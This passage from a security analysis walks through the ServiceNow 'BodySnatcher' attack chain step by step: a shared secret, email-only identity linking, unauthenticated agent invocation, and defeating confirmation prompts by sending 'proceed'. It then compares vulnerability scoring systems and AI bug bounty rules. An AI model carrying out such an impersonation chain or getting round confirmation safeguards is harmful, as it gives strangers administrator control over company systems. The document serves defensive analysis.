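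In Meta's diagram, as copied in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the overlap of any two properties has the label "Safe". But an injection could make an agent that reads arbitrary web pages (A) and edits a public wiki (C) vandalise the wiki. Meta could count a wiki worth protecting as a sensitive system, so that the agent also has B and is no longer in the "Safe" overlap. B and C would then be hard to separate, because any system where changes matter would be sensitive. Meta is more cautious in the text, which says that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not deal with excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

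Meta claims that following the rule reduces severity "deterministically". That is reasonable if the agent really lacks one of the properties, but the rule doesn't show how much severity falls, and it treats an agent that can edit one calendar like an agent that can edit a company's accounts. It also relies on the designer correctly judging which inputs are trustworthy, which didn't happen in the ServiceNow case.

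### The parts of BodySnatcher

Large companies use ServiceNow's platform to handle things like support tickets and equipment orders, and each customer has its own copy, called an instance. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a firm that sells security for business software, found that a stranger who knew an administrator's email address could make an agent create a new administrator account. The attack required a combination of four weaknesses, two of which didn't involve a language model.

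An attacker could get in through Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which runs fixed workflows such as filing a ticket. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow. For each kind of connection, ServiceNow stores settings that determine how the outside program proves its identity and how its users are matched to ServiceNow accounts. When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added connections that let other companies' agents communicate with its own.

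All of these new connections used the same secret in every customer's instance, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any customer with the connections active. The secret alone gave the sender no privileges, because the chatbot still treated them as an unknown outsider.

Account linking removed that protection. The new connections accepted an email address as proof of the sender's identity, with no second factor such as a code from a phone. A stranger who supplied the administrator's address could act as the administrator for the rest of the conversation.

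AppOmni calls the net risk of these two problems alone "relatively minimal". It reports that an attacker could at most have the chatbot send a human support worker a message that seemed to come from the administrator, for example asking for a new account. This worked only if the customer had set up hand-offs to human support, and the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. AppOmni may be slightly too reassuring, because it lists password resets and ticket filing as typical chatbot workflows but doesn't explain why an impersonator couldn't start one.

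The attack became much more serious because the chatbot also gave access to the agents. ServiceNow had built a separate interface for outside agents, which required an account. Internally, that interface only repackaged each request and passed it to the chatbot's queue, where a hidden workflow ran the chosen agent. Costello found that he could start the same workflow through the chatbot's own interface, which required no account. An agent would run if it was active and the apparent user had permission, although people had generally assumed that it could run only in a channel where the customer had deployed it.

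Finally, the attacker needed a useful agent to run, and ServiceNow shipped one among the example agents in its AI application. This record-management agent had a tool that could create records in any table. User accounts and the entries that give users their roles are both stored as table records, so the agent could create an account and then make it an administrator. The agent's identifier was the same in every instance, so an attacker didn't have to look for it.

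ServiceNow had put this tool in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each step. The attacker couldn't read these requests, which went to the outside address, but he could wait a few seconds and send a message telling the agent to proceed. The agent accepted the message because the software identified its sender as the administrator.

Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, describes how a flaw of this kind can let attackers use an agent as a proxy. As in Hardy's story, an outsider uses authority that isn't his. But Hardy's compiler identified its user correctly and mixed that user's authority with its own, whereas ServiceNow's software misidentified the user from the start.

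A designer following either of the newer rules might still have missed the problem. The trifecta requires a way to send data out to the attacker, and this attacker received no replies. Under the Rule of Two, the designer could have counted an administrator's messages as trustworthy input, which leaves the agent with only B and C, or counted them as untrustworthy and cited the confirmation step as the safeguard. Both defences fail when the attacker can pass as the trusted person, because the attacker then supplies the input and approves the result.

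### The score with and without the agent

NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* lists ServiceNow's CVSS vector for the flaw with a score of 9.3. The vector has the most severe value for every exploitability metric. It also rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, both for the vulnerable system and for subsequent systems.

ServiceNow's score of 9.3 for BodySnatcher combines the base answers with an Exploit Maturity value of "proof of concept", which means that attack code exists but nobody has reported attacks. In the calculator's score table, reproduced in Debian's *constants4.py*, the base answers alone give 10.0, the maximum, and the proof-of-concept value reduces this to 9.3. The NVD correctly labels the result CVSS-BT. But the official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), holds the 9.3 in a field named "baseScore", and Intruder's *CVE-2025-12420* also lists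 it as a base score. Comparing the 9.3 with another flaw's true base score understates BodySnatcher's severity by 0.7.

ServiceNow's answers on subsequent systems are uncertain. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) mentions a risk to connected systems, and a ServiceNow administrator could probably reach some of them. But Costello demonstrated only control of ServiceNow, and FIRST wants raters to score known damage. If the rater records no damage elsewhere, the base score is 9.3, and the proof-of-concept value lowers it to 8.9, which is "high". This base score matches the published 9.3 only by coincidence. Intruder also lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8 with scope unchanged, so whoever produced that vector counted only the damage to ServiceNow.

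To score the flaw without the agent, take the forged message to a support worker. The attacker still needs no account, but the support worker has to act on the request, so User Interaction is "active". The damage is a low loss of integrity in ServiceNow and nothing else. The calculator code from Red Hat (2023) then works as follows:

1. The vector belongs to a group whose most severe member scores 5.3.
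2. That member has "passive" user interaction, so this flaw is one step less severe, out of a possible four.
3. If the set of metrics that includes user interaction dropped to its next level, the table score would fall by 2.9. A quarter of that is 0.725.
4. Three sets have a lower level available, and the other two contribute nothing, so the average reduction is 0.24.
5. The score is 5.3 − 0.24 = 5.06, which rounds to 5.1.

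| What the rater counts | Base score | With proof-of-concept code |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack, damage to ServiceNow and connected systems | 10.0 | 9.3 (published) |
| Full attack, damage to ServiceNow only | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| No agent, forged message to support staff | 5.1 | 2.0 |

The agent thus takes the flaw from "medium" to "critical" on the base score, even when the rater ignores connected systems.

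The 5.1 is less certain than the other base scores. A rater could treat the forged message itself as the damage, whether or not anyone acts on it. User Interaction would then be "none" and the base score 6.9. Another rater could keep User Interaction "active" but count the optional hand-off to support staff as an attack requirement, since Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity* describes that metric as covering deployment conditions. The base score would then fall to 2.1. Counting an attack requirement would lower the full attack's score by only half a point, because the scores in FIRST's table are much closer together at the top.

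One outside rater scored the real flaw lower than ServiceNow did. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU121325 Improper authentication in Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API* (2026) recorded no damage to other systems, no loss of availability and no reported attack code, and called the risk "high". Its vector gives a score of 8.0. Without the entry for attack code, which doesn't describe the flaw itself, the score would be 9.3, or "critical".

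### Removing one part at a time

The calculator can also show how severe the flaw would still have been if ServiceNow had done one thing differently. The table lists base scores calculated first with ServiceNow's own ratings of the impact on connected systems, and then with damage to ServiceNow only.

| Change | With connected systems | ServiceNow only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Each customer has a different secret | 9.5 | 9.2 |
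| Account linking requires a second factor | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The chatbot cannot start agents | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| No ready-made agent, but the customer has built one as powerful | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| No ready-made agent, and no other agent worth attacking | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| A real employee has to confirm each step | 9.4 | 8.6 |

Requiring a second authentication factor is the most effective protection. According to AppOmni, it would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage, leaving the attacker an unknown outsider with a secret that conferred no privileges. AppOmni reports no damage the attacker could have done from that position. An attacker might still trick an employee into giving up a code, which is why AppOmni prefers authenticator apps to text messages, but that would be a different attack with its own severity score.

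Giving each customer a separate secret would lower the score very little, because the rater would change only Attack Complexity, from low to high. In practice it would greatly limit the damage, since one leaked secret would expose one company instead of every company with the connections active. The base score rates an attack on one system and ignores how many others the same secret exposes. ServiceNow's "yes" to the supplemental question on automation doesn't affect the base score.

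Requiring approval from a real employee also lowers the score only slightly, by changing User Interaction from "none" to "active". This may be fair if employees approve such requests without reading them, but it seems too harsh if the request reads "make this unknown account an administrator" and goes to someone who handles three of them a year.

Without the ready-made agent, the result would depend on the customer's own agents. A company with no powerful agent would face only the forged message. A company with an equivalent agent would still have a critical flaw, although the attacker would have to find out that agent's identifier. The agent would also have to be able to make changes, because one that could only look up records would send its findings to the address the attacker couldn't read.

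ServiceNow initially responded by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes", because a customer's own code could still combine weak account linking with a powerful agent. AppOmni also advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use, since this attack could run any active agent, even one that had not been deployed.

### "The most severe" AI flaw

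AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", and SecurityBrief UK quotes Costello making nearly the same claim. AppOmni does not name another flaw for comparison or give a measure of severity.

Standard scores give the claim some support. On CVSS 3.1, BodySnatcher scores 9.8, higher than the 9.3 Microsoft gave EchoLeak. This makes sense because EchoLeak mainly let an attacker read data, while BodySnatcher let an attacker take control. But under 3.1, any flaw with unchanged scope and the worst value for every other base metric scores 9.8, and the base values ServiceNow chose under 4.0 produce the maximum score of 10.0. Scores this close to the maximum can't show that BodySnatcher is more severe than every other flaw that lets a stranger take over an agent product.

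AppOmni reports that nearly half of its own Fortune 100 customers use the two ServiceNow applications. This figure covers only AppOmni's customers, not the whole Fortune 100, and doesn't show how many of them had the vulnerable connections active, so it isn't enough to establish how many organizations were exposed.

AppOmni also has a commercial interest, since its report ends by promoting AgentGuard, a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. The product's press release, which quotes Costello, leads with blocking prompt injection, but BodySnatcher's attacker didn't have to hide instructions in a document, because ServiceNow's software presented him as an administrator giving an order. ServiceNow confirmed the flaw and rated it critical, so the finding stands, but only AppOmni has made the superlative claim about it.

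No one has reported an attack that used the flaw, so "most severe" here doesn't mean "most harmful". ServiceNow had repaired its hosted instances before AppOmni published its findings. In January 2026 CISA recorded no exploitation, although it rated the technical impact "total". Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-12420* lists an exploit-prediction score of 0.1 per cent.

The term "AI-driven" is harder to defend, because shared passwords and weak identity checks are old mistakes that would have been just as serious if they had exposed a conventional program that could create accounts. Cybersecurity Help classed the flaw as improper authentication, the ordinary category for software that fails to check who someone is. ServiceNow chose "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits the over-powerful agent better. AppOmni's own title, which Security Boulevard's *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)*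 reproduces, includes both "Broken Authentication" and "Agentic Hijacking".

Two arguments support AppOmni's view. First, ServiceNow added the weak connections specifically so that agents could talk to each other, so the authentication failure resulted from the move to agents. Second, the agent solved a practical problem for the attacker. He needed the new account's identifier to make it an administrator, but he couldn't see the identifier because the replies went elsewhere. He could ask the agent to create the account and promote it in one message, and the agent carried the identifier from the first step to the second. With a conventional interface that created one record per request, he would have needed another way to learn the identifier.

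Even so, the model followed its instructions correctly, and the failure was in the software that identified the user. AppOmni's more modest statement, that agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws", fits the evidence much better than its superlative claim.

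## Scoring systems made for agents

The software-security group OWASP has tried to measure how much agents amplify ordinary flaws. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for the agent's capabilities. According to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), the group presented a draft at its Global AppSec conference and expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and no later version seems to have appeared.

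### How AIVSS works

In ordinary software, the application's permissions limit the damage a flaw can do. OWASP argues that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent, because an agent can plan, use tools and remember. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it becomes critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

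The rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Takes structured input only | Uses plain language for questions and look-ups | Plain-language prompts drive planning and tool use |
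| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Full record of every decision | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers the current session | Remembers across sessions |
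| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of account | Can take on roles or cross between customers |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

Two formulas combine the sum of these factors with the CVSS score:

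- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift is a fraction of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if safeguards are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong (validated and effective in real use). The default threat multiplier is 0.97, and the default mitigation factor is 1.00. The rater rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity using the CVSS bands.

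OWASP sets the default threat multiplier close to the maximum because attackers can write prompt injections in plain language and can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. It therefore considers the gap between a demonstration and a real attack "negligible". The EchoLeak and BodySnatcher demonstrations led to no reported attacks, so they don't support this view. However, they are a poor test of it because the vendors had already repaired their hosted services.

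AIVSS accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores, so a rater can't start from Microsoft's or the NVD's score for EchoLeak, which both use version 3.1.

### One flaw in two agents

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges plants false material in the database that a company's public-relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8, and the agent's factors add up to 7.5. The calculation with the default values is:

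1. The gap is 10 − 5.8 = 4.2.
2. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06.
3. The score is 5.8 + 3.06 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9, or "high".

Suppose the company has a second agent that only answers staff questions from the same database. It can't change anything, an employee checks every answer, and the software logs each step. A rater could give it 1 for Persistence because the database lasts between sessions, 0.5 each for Language and Non-determinism, and 0 for every other factor. If the CVSS answers stay the same, the uplift is 4.2 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.81 and the score is 6.6, or "medium".

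AIVSS is most useful in cases like this. A security team with time to deal with only one agent should start with the one that acts unsupervised, but identical CVSS scores of 5.8 would not show which agent that is.

The threat multiplier can also change the severity band. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw in the public-relations agent, its score would rise to 8.95, which rounds to 9.0, or "critical". If the attack were only theoretical, the score would be 7.4.

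### BodySnatcher on AIVSS

The CVSS metric values ServiceNow chose give BodySnatcher a base score of 10.0, which AIVSS cannot raise. The published score of 9.3 is also a poor starting point because it already accounts for the state of the attack code, which AIVSS would count again. If only damage to ServiceNow is counted, the base score is also 9.3, and AIVSS could add at most 0.7.

One reasonable set of factor ratings is:

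| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | The agent asked for confirmation before each step |
| Tools | 1 | Its tool could create records in any table |
| Language | 1 | Plain-language messages directed the tool |
| Context | 0 | It acted on the messages alone |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | A model chose the steps, within a set workflow |
| Opacity | 0.5 | A guess, because public accounts say little about logs |
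| Persistence | 0.5 | It carried the new account's identifier from one step to the next |
| Identity | 1 | It acted for whichever user the software named |
| Multi-agent | 0.5 | The connections served outside agents, though the attack used one agent |
| Self-modification | 0 | Nobody has reported any |

The sum is 5, so the uplift is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.34 and the score is 9.6. Some of these ratings are debatable. The attacker supplied the confirmations, so a rater could argue that no genuine person approved anything and give Autonomy a 1, which would raise the score to 9.7. No combination of ratings could take the score below 9.3 or above 10.0, so rating the ten factors can't move BodySnatcher out of the "critical" band.

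The agent raised the CVSS base score by 4.2 points, from 5.1 to 9.3. AIVSS adds only another 0.3, because the CVSS damage ratings already reflect most of the agent's power.

The mitigation factor matters far more here. OWASP describes partial mitigations as incomplete, impossible to enforce reliably, or not validated against realistic misuse. The confirmation step in BodySnatcher fits that description, although the attacker got past it by sending a message. Counting it as a partial mitigation multiplies the score by 0.83, which lowers it from 9.6 to 8.0, or "high". Another rater could call the safeguard ineffective and leave the score at 9.6. OWASP's explanation of the default supports that reading, because it tells raters to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated safeguards. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and whether BodySnatcher is rated critical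 depends on which one a rater follows.

### Crowding at the top of the scale

OWASP works through one scenario for each of ten categories of agent risk, using the default multipliers throughout:

| Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
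| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Control of critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

On CVSS, three of these are critical, three high, three medium and one low. On AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. The first eight range from 5.8 to 9.4 on CVSS but only from 8.9 to 10.0 on AIVSS. The last two widen the AIVSS range slightly.

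Apart from ties, the only change in the order is that the cascading-failures scenario overtakes identity impersonation. The formula brings the scores closer together because every example involves a powerful agent. With a factor sum of 6.5, the uplift fills 63 per cent of the gap, so two flaws that are one point apart on CVSS end up 0.37 apart on AIVSS. OWASP tells readers to treat scores within one band as equivalent when they set priorities, so a team that follows this advice cannot rank the seven critical scenarios.

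The examples are meant to illustrate serious dangers, and a company with many limited agents would get a wider range of scores. But the document would make a better case for AIVSS if it included an example of a limited agent.

The formula also produces odd results at the bottom of the scale. If an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 only writes hateful text, which scores 0.0 on CVSS, AIVSS raises the score to 7.3, which is "high". OWASP has no rule telling raters to stop when the CVSS score is 0, though any sensible rater would, and its reporting format accepts such a score.

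The largest uplift in OWASP's examples depends on a scoring mistake. In the goal-manipulation scenario, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal over a series of conversations. OWASP rates User Interaction as "active" because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but FIRST defines that metric to cover only people other than the attacker, so the rating should be "none". Correcting it raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6, which reduces the uplift from 5.0 to 2.3. OWASP uses this scenario as its main illustration of a minor technical flaw that an agent makes serious, but the flaw is more severe on its own than OWASP's CVSS score indicates.

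### Counting the same power twice

A rater may count an agent's tools twice, once in the CVSS score and again as a separate factor. OWASP tells raters to judge damage to subsequent systems by everything the compromised agent can reach, including through its tools. Raters then give the agent up to a full point for having those tools.

In the critical-systems scenario, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The CVSS score includes a high loss of availability because the water stops. The agent then gets 1 for Tools because it controls the pumps. Without that point, the AIVSS score would be 8.9 instead of 9.2, and the flaw would be rated "high" instead of "critical". Double counting matters much less for flaws near the top of the scale, which have little room to rise. In the tool-misuse scenario,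 for example, the Tools factor adds only 0.06.

The document's examples don't always score the agent itself. If they did, the two ratings could be defended as measuring different things, because CVSS covers the damage from one attack while the factor covers the agent's power in general. The scale's wording suggests that raters should score the agent, since 0 means that the agent "does not possess this characteristic". But in the supply-chain scenario the agent gets 0 for Language because plain language plays no part in the attack, whether or not the agent uses it. In the impersonation scenario, in which an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, several of the ratings describe the attacker's own agent. Two raters could follow different examples from the same document and reach quite different sums.

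### Equal weights and the mitigation floor

All ten factors have equal weight, so the ability to write and run code counts as much as the use of plain language. Some factors also do little to distinguish agents, since Opacity gets a full point in all ten examples and Autonomy gets one in nine.

In December 2025, OWASP surveyed contributors to the project on how severe they considered the ten risk categories. It concludes that the results justify a "weighted, multi-factor" approach, but the formula has no weights, and the survey couldn't have supplied them because it ranked the risk categories, not the factors. OWASP presents the survey as an outside check, but it isn't much of one because the respondents had worked on the project. They ranked goal manipulation near the top, yet the example for that category has the lowest score of the ten. This is only weak evidence against the formula, since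 one scenario can't represent a whole category.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings by severity but don't measure how far apart they are. The step from 5 to 6 may represent a different amount of harm from the step from 9 to 10, so nobody should average the scores across findings. The same objection applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds up ten ordinal ratings as if half a point for memory were worth exactly as much as half a point for tools.

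The mitigation factor has a floor of 0.67, so strong safeguards can reduce the score by at most a third. OWASP says the figure came from "framework design consensus", calls it provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. It says a floor is needed because agents behave in ways that no tested safeguard can fully cover.

A flaw in an agent with strong mitigation can't score above 6.7, and one in an agent with partial mitigation can't score above 8.3, even while attackers are exploiting it. Only a flaw in an agent with weak or absent safeguards can be rated critical, so a company can avoid that rating by persuading its assessor that its safeguards are at least partial. The mitigation factor reduces both the CVSS part of the score and the uplift, which undercuts OWASP's description of the CVSS score as a "risk floor". BodySnatcher's 9.3 would become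 6.5 with strong mitigation.

For some safeguards that is still far too high. For example, a second authentication factor would have cut BodySnatcher's CVSS score to 0.0. A rater who records the second factor as a strong mitigation gets 6.5. A rater who instead changes the CVSS answers and applies the formula literally gets 4.9, even though the attack would do no damage.

When the uplift is much bigger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises the company to restrict the agent by giving it fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human oversight. This is useful advice for prompt injection, which developers can rarely rule out. But OWASP also says that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". In the goal-manipulation scenario, for example, cutting the CVSS score from 2.1 to zero would lower the AIVSS score only from 7.1 to 6.3. This is a strange property for a vulnerability score, because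 a fully repaired flaw is no longer a danger, however powerful the agent.

AIVSS works better for rating how a company has set up an agent than for rating a flaw. OWASP partly recommends using it this way. Under its guide, a committee uses AIVSS scores to help classify each agent system as high, moderate or low risk before release, and reassesses the system after major changes to its tools, models or connections. A vendor can't publish one AIVSS score that suits every customer, because one customer may let an agent act alone while another approves its every step. CVSS keeps circumstances like these in its environmental metrics and labels the scores that include them. An AIVSS score is a single number, and OWASP's text makes reporting the underlying ratings optional, although the reporting format in its appendix requires them.

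### A decision instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a formula. The user answers a few questions, each with two or three options, and follows the tree to an action. It is called "stakeholder-specific" because different parties use different trees, since a supplier has to decide whether to write a fix and a customer has to decide how soon to install it.

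CISA has its own version with four questions. Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so? Could an attacker automate the attack? Would it give the attacker partial or total control? And how badly would it affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being? The tree then leads to one of four decisions:

- **Track:** repair the flaw within the normal update schedule.
- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch closely for changes.
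- **Attend:** involve supervisors and repair it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve the leadership and repair it as soon as possible.

CISA rated BodySnatcher's technical impact "total", and ServiceNow said that an attacker could automate the attack. With those two answers fixed, CISA's tree gives:

| Effect on mission and well-being | No known attacks or attack code | Attacks under way |
|---|---|---|
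| Low | Track | Attend |
| Medium | Track | Act |
| High | Attend | Act |

Under SSVC, many companies could therefore leave this flaw for their normal update schedule if nobody was attacking it, even though it let a stranger create an administrator and both CVSS and AIVSS put it at the top of their scales. Security teams have far more critical flaws than they can repair at once, and SSVC gives most of the urgent places to flaws that attackers already use. A decision to wait can be out of date within a day if attacks begin.

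SSVC avoids false precision, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can see which answer led to it. However, it doesn't rank two flaws that both lead to "Track". CISA's questions don't mention tools, memory or human approval, so an agent's powers count only through the answers on control and on the organisation's mission. If the vendor runs the service, the customer has no update to install and can do little after a decision to "Act" except switch off the agent.

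OWASP is working with partners from industry and universities to draft an SSVC method for agents. It wants companies to use this method to turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions about repairs. However, if most findings about powerful agents are rated "critical", the bands will be of little use in those decisions.

### A separate score for agent skills

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, propose a score for skills, the add-ons that outside developers write to give agents new abilities. Users of OpenClaw, for example, can download skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. The Skill Agentic Risk Score, or SARS, has five dimensions, which a language model rates from 0 to 3 after reading the skill's instructions, code and settings:

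| Dimension (weight) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Fidelity Risk (2) | Instructions are fixed | User's text feeds one fixed operation | User's text can influence settings or the choice of tool | User's text goes straight into the instructions |
| Data Gravity (1.5) | Public data | Internal but not sensitive | Personal or financial data, or credentials | Health records, private keys or payment details |
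| Action Irreversibility (1.5) | Reads only | Easy to undo | Only partly reversible | Permanent |
| Blast Radius (2) | One user's own resources | A team | Everyone on a platform | Other systems or organisations |
| Chain Amplification (2) | No extra danger when combined with other skills | Slight extra danger | Opens real attack paths | Enables theft, spread or a lasting foothold |

The formula, with each dimension abbreviated to its initials, is:

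SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

The largest possible weighted sum is 27, so the division produces a scale from 0 to 10. The bands are almost the same as in CVSS.

The paper's worked example is a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes the messages that match a request. It gets 3 for instructions, 2 for data, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for blast radius and 2 for chaining. The weighted sum is 19.5 and the score is 7.2, or "high". Hossain and colleagues give it 1 for blast radius because the harm stays within the requesting user's mailbox, but by their own definitions the rating should be 0. That would lower the score to 6.5, or "medium". A language model applying the scale to thousands of skills will probably make mistakes too, since the scale's designers made one on an easy case.

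Hossain and colleagues give three dimensions more weight because code-scanning tools are least able to detect them. They give data and irreversibility less weight because these overlap with the damage that CVSS measures. But they report SARS and CVSS scores separately, so nothing gets counted twice and the overlap isn't a good reason for lower weights. They describe the weights as a design choice. To test them, they recalculated the score for the average profile of skills that poison an agent's memory, using equal weights, and it moved only from 6.65 to 6.59. That profile has similar ratings on all five dimensions, so changing the weights could hardly have affected its score. The weights matter more when the ratings are uneven. For example, a skill that permanently deletes a patient's own health records on a fixed instruction, rated 3 for both data and irreversibility and 0 for the other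 three dimensions, scores 3.3 ("low") with the paper's weights and 4.0 ("medium") with equal ones.

The paper's best idea is to keep SARS separate from CVSS. Hossain and colleagues argue that CVSS measures how dangerous something is as code, while SARS measures how dangerous it is as part of an agent, and that a combined score would hide cases where the two differ. AIVSS combines both kinds of danger in one score, so OWASP has to tell readers to check the factor ratings to find out why a score is high.

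SARS can't replace a vulnerability score, because it rates what a skill could do, not who can send it instructions. For example, a rater who treated ServiceNow's record-management agent as a skill could give it 3 for instructions, 3 for data, 1 for irreversibility (an administrator can delete an unwanted account), 2 for blast radius and 3 for chaining, for a score of 8.1. Fixing the identity check that let strangers reach the agent wouldn't change that score. SARS therefore suits a marketplace deciding which skills to accept better than a company deciding which flaw to fix. The paper's own results show that scores also depend heavily on which language model does the rating.

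### Who uses these systems

SSVC is the only one of the three with clear official use, because CISA publishes SSVC answers for disclosed flaws.

There is little evidence that anyone uses AIVSS scores. When OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main security risks in agents, it said the list would connect to AIVSS and other projects. The list and AIVSS share much of their classification of risks, but a company can use the list without calculating a score. OWASP also reported that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to or incorporate its work on agent threats, but that work is a separate project from AIVSS.

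The AIVSS document describes organisations that have used the system successfully "over multiple assessment cycles", but names none. The claim is hard to reconcile with the document's date, because version 0.8 introduced a new quantitative model. Contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and NIST, but that doesn't mean their employers have adopted the system. The most likely route to wider use is through the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which co-published version 0.8. OWASP released a mapping between AIVSS and the company's framework, AIUC-1, so that firms can use the two together in compliance work.

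SARS seems to be used only on its creators' own public leaderboard, which held 1,299 evaluations in May 2026. Hossain and colleagues suggest that marketplaces could require skills to meet a SARS threshold before publication, but they don't report that any marketplace does.

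## How vendors and bounty programmes decide what counts

Before a reported flaw in an AI agent is scored, the vendor usually decides whether it counts as one. The vendor compares the report with its own rules and decides whether to fix the behaviour, pay the finder and publish anything. Most reports lead to no change. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received over 140 reports in the first year it paid for flaws in its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to act. The rate was similar across Google's other bounties.

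Vendors now have much more to read. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents both to find flaws and to write about them. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a separate Google programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities after invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Strict rules help reviewers reject invalid reports quickly, but they can also exclude real flaws.

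### Four sets of rules

Microsoft sorts reports with its *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* sets the rewards for its consumer assistant.

Google opened a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. But *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection among the problems the programme covers. Both accounts can be true if Google rejects injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that do damage.

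OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that may not qualify under its older security bounty. Anthropic (2026) has closed its former disclosure programme and sends finders to its public bounty, which covers only its infrastructure and code. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays separately for universal jailbreaks, which work whatever the user asks for. It is not obvious whether a flaw in an agent belongs to the code or the model, but Anthropic has paid for at least one prompt injection. It paid $100 for one in a code-review tool, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

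| Vendor | Accepts | Excludes | Severity and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injections that steal another user's data or take privileged actions as that user | Injections that affect only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) | Critical if the victim does nothing, Important if the victim has to click; $250 to $30,000 for consumer Copilot |
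| Google | Changes to a victim's account or data, theft of sensitive data, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, injections that affect only content | Tiers by product and type of damage; up to $20,000 for changes and $15,000 for theft |
| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent in at least half of attempts | Jailbreaks and policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | No tiers or amounts in the announcement |
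| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 for the injection in the code-review tool |

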